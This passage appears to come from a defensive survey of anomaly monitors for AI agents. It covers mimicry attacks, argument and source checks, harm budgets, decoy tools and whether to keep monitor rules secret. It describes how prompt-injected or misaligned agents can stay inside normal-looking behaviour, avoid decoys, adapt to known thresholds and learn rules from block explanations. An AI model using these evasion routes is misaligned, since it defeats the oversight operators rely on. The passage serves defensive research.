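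In 2023, Akul Goyal and colleagues described mimicry against provenance-based detectors too. *ProvAgent* lists UNICORN among the earlier systems that are highly vulnerable to it. In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain that these detectors are generally vulnerable because they judge a process largely by its connections, some of which an attacker can influence.

Inoue and Somayaji thought that defenders worried too much about mimicry. They reviewed the attacks in Forrest and colleagues' original study and judged that only one could reasonably have used mimicry. The others exploited coding errors and risky features, which left the attacker little choice about what the program did next. They also argued that efforts to resist mimicry had led monitors to raise more false alarms or detect fewer kinds of attack.

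This argument is weaker for AI agents. The mimicry that Inoue and Somayaji discuss requires the attacker to run their own code inside a program. An agent, however, takes instructions in ordinary language and already has tools that can do harm. The "read, send" theft is harmful and looks normal even if the attacker does nothing to disguise it.

### What have defenders measured?

Four recent studies measured how well monitors withstand mimicry in ordinary computing. None of them tested a monitor for AI agents.

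*Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Pandey, Singh and Pathak, 2026) tested a monitor for cloud accounts that scores each action from 0 to 100 using eight features, such as login time, location and rate of calls. The simulated attacker had valid credentials and had watched the account's owner for 72 hours, but had no access to the monitor's model. The monitor caught 235 of 280 mimicry events (83.9%), compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for three other kinds of attack.

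All 45 misses fell in the first seven days of a user's baseline, when the monitor had little history to compare with. Pandey and colleagues suggest extending this period to 21 days and applying stricter thresholds during it. They estimate that their proposed changes would cut the miss rate from 16.1% to below 8%, but they based the estimate on the same 45 misses and have not tested the changes.

The 83.9% is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in practice. All the data are synthetic. Pandey and colleagues say they measured performance on the fifth of the records they held out from training, but the four attack tests cover all 1,275 attack records in the dataset, so most of those records must have been in the training portion. The monitor also doesn't necessarily stop the attacks it catches. The mimicry events had an average score of 63.4, and a score between 50 and 80 only makes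 the user confirm their identity again.

If an agent monitor also misses the most attacks when its baseline is new, an operator who discards the baseline after every upgrade returns the monitor to that weak period.

In *From Alerts to Intelligence*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested SHIELD, a monitor that uses a language model to investigate suspicious parts of a computer's logs. They added fake events to make malicious processes and files resemble benign ones. Adding 1,000 events did not change the results, but adding 4,000 reduced correct detections from 15 to 14 and raised false alarms from zero to three, so precision fell from 1.00 to 0.82.

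That is a small change, but SHIELD found only 15 of the 47 malicious items before anyone added fake events, so it missed 32 without any mimicry. Flash, an earlier detector, found 43 of the 47 but raised 17,272 false alarms. Fake events may have little effect on SHIELD partly because it reports only the clearest cases.

Sang and colleagues report that their detector's AUROC fell by less than 10% under five kinds of manipulation. *ProvAgent* also kept a stable detection rate. It learns what each identity on a computer normally does, so a process looks more suspicious when it copies behavior that is normal for a different identity. But the tests of *ProvAgent* and SHIELD both used the attack program that Goyal and colleagues released for earlier detectors, and the tests of *MirGuard* used attacks based on earlier studies. An attacker who studied one of these newer systems might do better.

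### Checking arguments and their sources

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, developed one of the early answers to mimicry. Their monitor learns what the arguments of each system call normally look like. For text, one of its models uses the mean length μ and variance σ² of past values. For a longer text of length l, the probability of a deviation at least as large is at most

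σ² / (l − μ)².

Suppose that in an email assistant's past runs, recipients' addresses averaged 20 characters, with a standard deviation of 5. For a 70-character text, the upper bound on the probability of a length that far from the average is 25/2,500, or 0.01, which is low enough to look suspicious. For an attacker's 22-character address, the bound is 25/4, which is above 1 and so gives no reason to suspect the address. Mutz and colleagues state that their monitor can't detect an attack whose arguments are indistinguishable from normal ones.

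Checking an argument's source is more useful here than checking its form, because an attacker can easily choose an address of normal length but can't make it come from the user's request. Some attacks can still look like normal behavior when the monitor checks sources. For example, an attacker may want the agent to send something harmful to a known contact. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Sentry remains vulnerable to attacks that fit both the usual structure and the user's apparent intent.

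Each added detail also increases the number of patterns the monitor can distinguish, so the operator needs more traces to avoid false alarms. By Inoue and Somayaji's count, a monitor like Forrest and colleagues' can distinguish wc² patterns, where w is the window size and c is the number of different calls. For the four email tools and w = 2, that is 2 × 4² = 32 patterns. Splitting "send" into three symbols by the source of the address gives six symbols and 72 patterns. It therefore makes sense to add detail only where it removes a serious overlap, such as for recipients and payments, and to leave harmless lookups coarse.

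### Limiting total effects

Harm can also build up from calls that each look ordinary, as in the STAC benchmark. Kekatos and colleagues note that more than 90% of the benchmark's attacks succeed. A learned state machine can make this worse. With k = 0 or k = 1, the email machine accepts any number of reads before a send, so it would accept a run that reads a whole mailbox. A limit of ten reads per run would prevent that, even if nobody could tell which reads were harmful.

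*RATION* (2026), an access-control system for agents, uses a language model to extract such limits from the user's request. A limit can restrict an argument to certain values, set a maximum for one call, or cap a total for the whole task, such as the number of calls or the sum of all payments. The model isn't allowed to add limits that aren't in the request, so a user who mentions no maximum gets no protection from this step.

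*CASEL* (2026), a system that decides when an agent may act without further checks, can keep a running total of the estimated harm from calls that run directly. A call may run directly only if adding its estimated harm r̄ keeps the total within a budget B. If every estimate is at least as high as the true expected harm at that step, the expected harm from all direct calls is at most B.

For example, with an estimated harm of 0.02 per email and a budget of 0.5, the assistant can send 25 emails before the system intervenes. If the true expected harm is 0.1 per email, those emails have an expected harm of 2.5, five times the budget. For this reason, *CASEL* describes the method as "conditional accounting, not a reliability guarantee." The condition is that the system doesn't underestimate harm, which is hardest to meet against an adversary, who will prefer the actions whose harm it underestimates.

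A limit of five outside emails a day still allows 150 in 30 days, so an operator who worries about slow leaks also needs to cap the total over a longer period. Any cap low enough to stop an attack may also stop a busy user. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for nested limits on files, networks and spending, which reduce both the possible damage and what the agent can do.

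### Decoy tools

A decoy is something a legitimate agent has no reason to use, so using it is a sign of trouble. Decoys don't require a model of normal behavior. *AgentShield* combines three fake tools and five fake credentials with an allowlist of approved values for recipients, bank accounts and web addresses.

In the standard test, it caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. A second test used 48 attacks written to avoid detection, some by an attacker who knew all three defenses. The plan was for 1,728 runs across four models, but the detailed results list 1,722.

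| Model | Successful attacks | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The finding that no attack on commercial models evaded detection therefore rests on 43 successful attacks against one model. Even with all 43 caught, the true miss rate could be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence). On the two open-weight models, seven of 41 attacks evaded detection, all because of two gaps in the allowlist check that *AgentShield*'s developers consider fixable. The developers also wrote the attacks by hand, so an automated search might find others.

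In the adaptive runs on GPT-4o-mini, agents called the decoy tools only 15 times, so the other layers must have caught at least 28 of the 43 attacks. In the standard test on the same model, agents triggered the decoys 15 times and the allowlist 120 times. Most of the evidence therefore supports the allowlist, a list of approved values that somebody has to write for each agent.

The paper also reports that agents called the fake tools 87 times across all the adaptive runs. It presents these as calls made despite warnings about the traps, but the total includes attacks that told the agent to use a fake tool by name, so it doesn't show that warnings have no effect. Other evidence is mixed. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoy servers, cites a finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognized, while *Say Shibboleth* (2026), on identifying attacking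 agents, notes that agents can also recognize decoys and avoid them.

An agent may also have no reason to touch a decoy. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) studied small language models attacking a mock database. In two exploratory runs, the attacking agent ignored every decoy because a real leaked key was available. In a larger test, Ghifiardi compared leaving the leak open with two ways of closing it, with 20 runs each.

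| Defense | Runs in which the agent stole the data | Runs in which the monitor cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| Leak removed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak replaced with a fake key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft, and the fake key added a way to detect attempts. In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key took the fake one and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of a decoy as a strong sign but not proof, and responding with easily reversed measures, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

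These results suggest that decoys do little about the overlap between harmful and normal behavior. A hijacked email assistant that can do harm with its ordinary send tool doesn't need to call a fake one. *AgentShield* acknowledges that an attack using approved tools, values and recipients gets past all three layers. The fake tools appear in the agent's own tool list, with deliberately obvious names like "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server" so that no agent uses them by accident. A capable misaligned agent that wanted to avoid notice would presumably also avoid them.

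### What does a monitor achieve if it confines an attack but doesn't detect it?

A monitor that blocks everything outside the learned limits reduces the attacker's options even if it never raises an alarm. If the email assistant can only write to known contacts, a hijacked run may still send a misleading message to a colleague, but it can't send the mailbox's contents to a stranger.

In the evaluation of *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, the harm an attacker who knew every threshold could do depended on the attacker's persistence. When the attacker ignored the monitor and tried to do as much damage as possible, the monitor caught the attack on every machine before it did any harm. An attacker with a single covert attempt could do only a limited amount of harm, which a formula gives exactly. But an attacker who adjusted the plan at every step still got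 past the monitor.

Confinement and detection work best together. Suppose a limit caps the loss from each attack at L, and the operator detects each attack independently with probability p. The first detection takes 1/p attacks on average, so the expected loss by then is at most L/p. With a limit of $100 and a 2% chance of detection, this bound is $5,000. Halving the limit reduces the bound as much as doubling the chance of detection. Without detection, the losses continue until someone notices them another way, such as through a customer's complaint.

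Unlike confinement, an alarm can also point the operator to the message that contained the planted text, so the operator can delete the text and check which other runs read it. If the monitor accepts the attack, it may even learn from the attack in its next update.

### Should the specification be secret?

Anyone with a readable specification can run the overlap test, including an attacker. An attacker who also knows the abstraction could use the test to learn which harmful traces the monitor accepts.

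Keeping the learned limits secret gives limited protection against this. Inoue and Somayaji point out that an attacker can easily obtain an ordinary program's normal profile by running a copy and recording its calls. Outsiders usually can't run a company's email assistant, but they can guess that it reads and answers messages. They may also be able to write to it and watch how it responds. If the monitor gives the agent a reason for each blocked call, each explanation reveals more of its rules, and a misaligned agent would receive those explanations directly.

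Tests of a defense should therefore assume that the attacker knows how it works. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), which describes a system for testing defenses against prompt injection, treats such tests as decisive for any claim of robustness. Knowing the defense can make attacks much more successful. *AgentShield* cites a 2025 study by Milad Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with this knowledge bypassed all 12 defenses tested, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

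Some rules are safer to publish than others. An operator can safely publish "Every payment needs the user's approval" if the approval check is sound, because an attacker who obeys the rule can't make an unapproved payment. But an attacker can obey "No run has more than three calls" and still steal a security code. Hiding this second rule would protect the operator only until somebody guessed it, whereas a reviewer who can read it may notice that it prevents little harm and suggest a better one.

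An operator can publish the general rules and keep some details private. Fake credentials have to stay secret to be useful, and an attacker could use a list of approved recipients to choose which accounts to take over. Attackers also shouldn't be able to predict which runs a person will review. Independent reviewers can still read the rules and run the overlap test before an attacker does.
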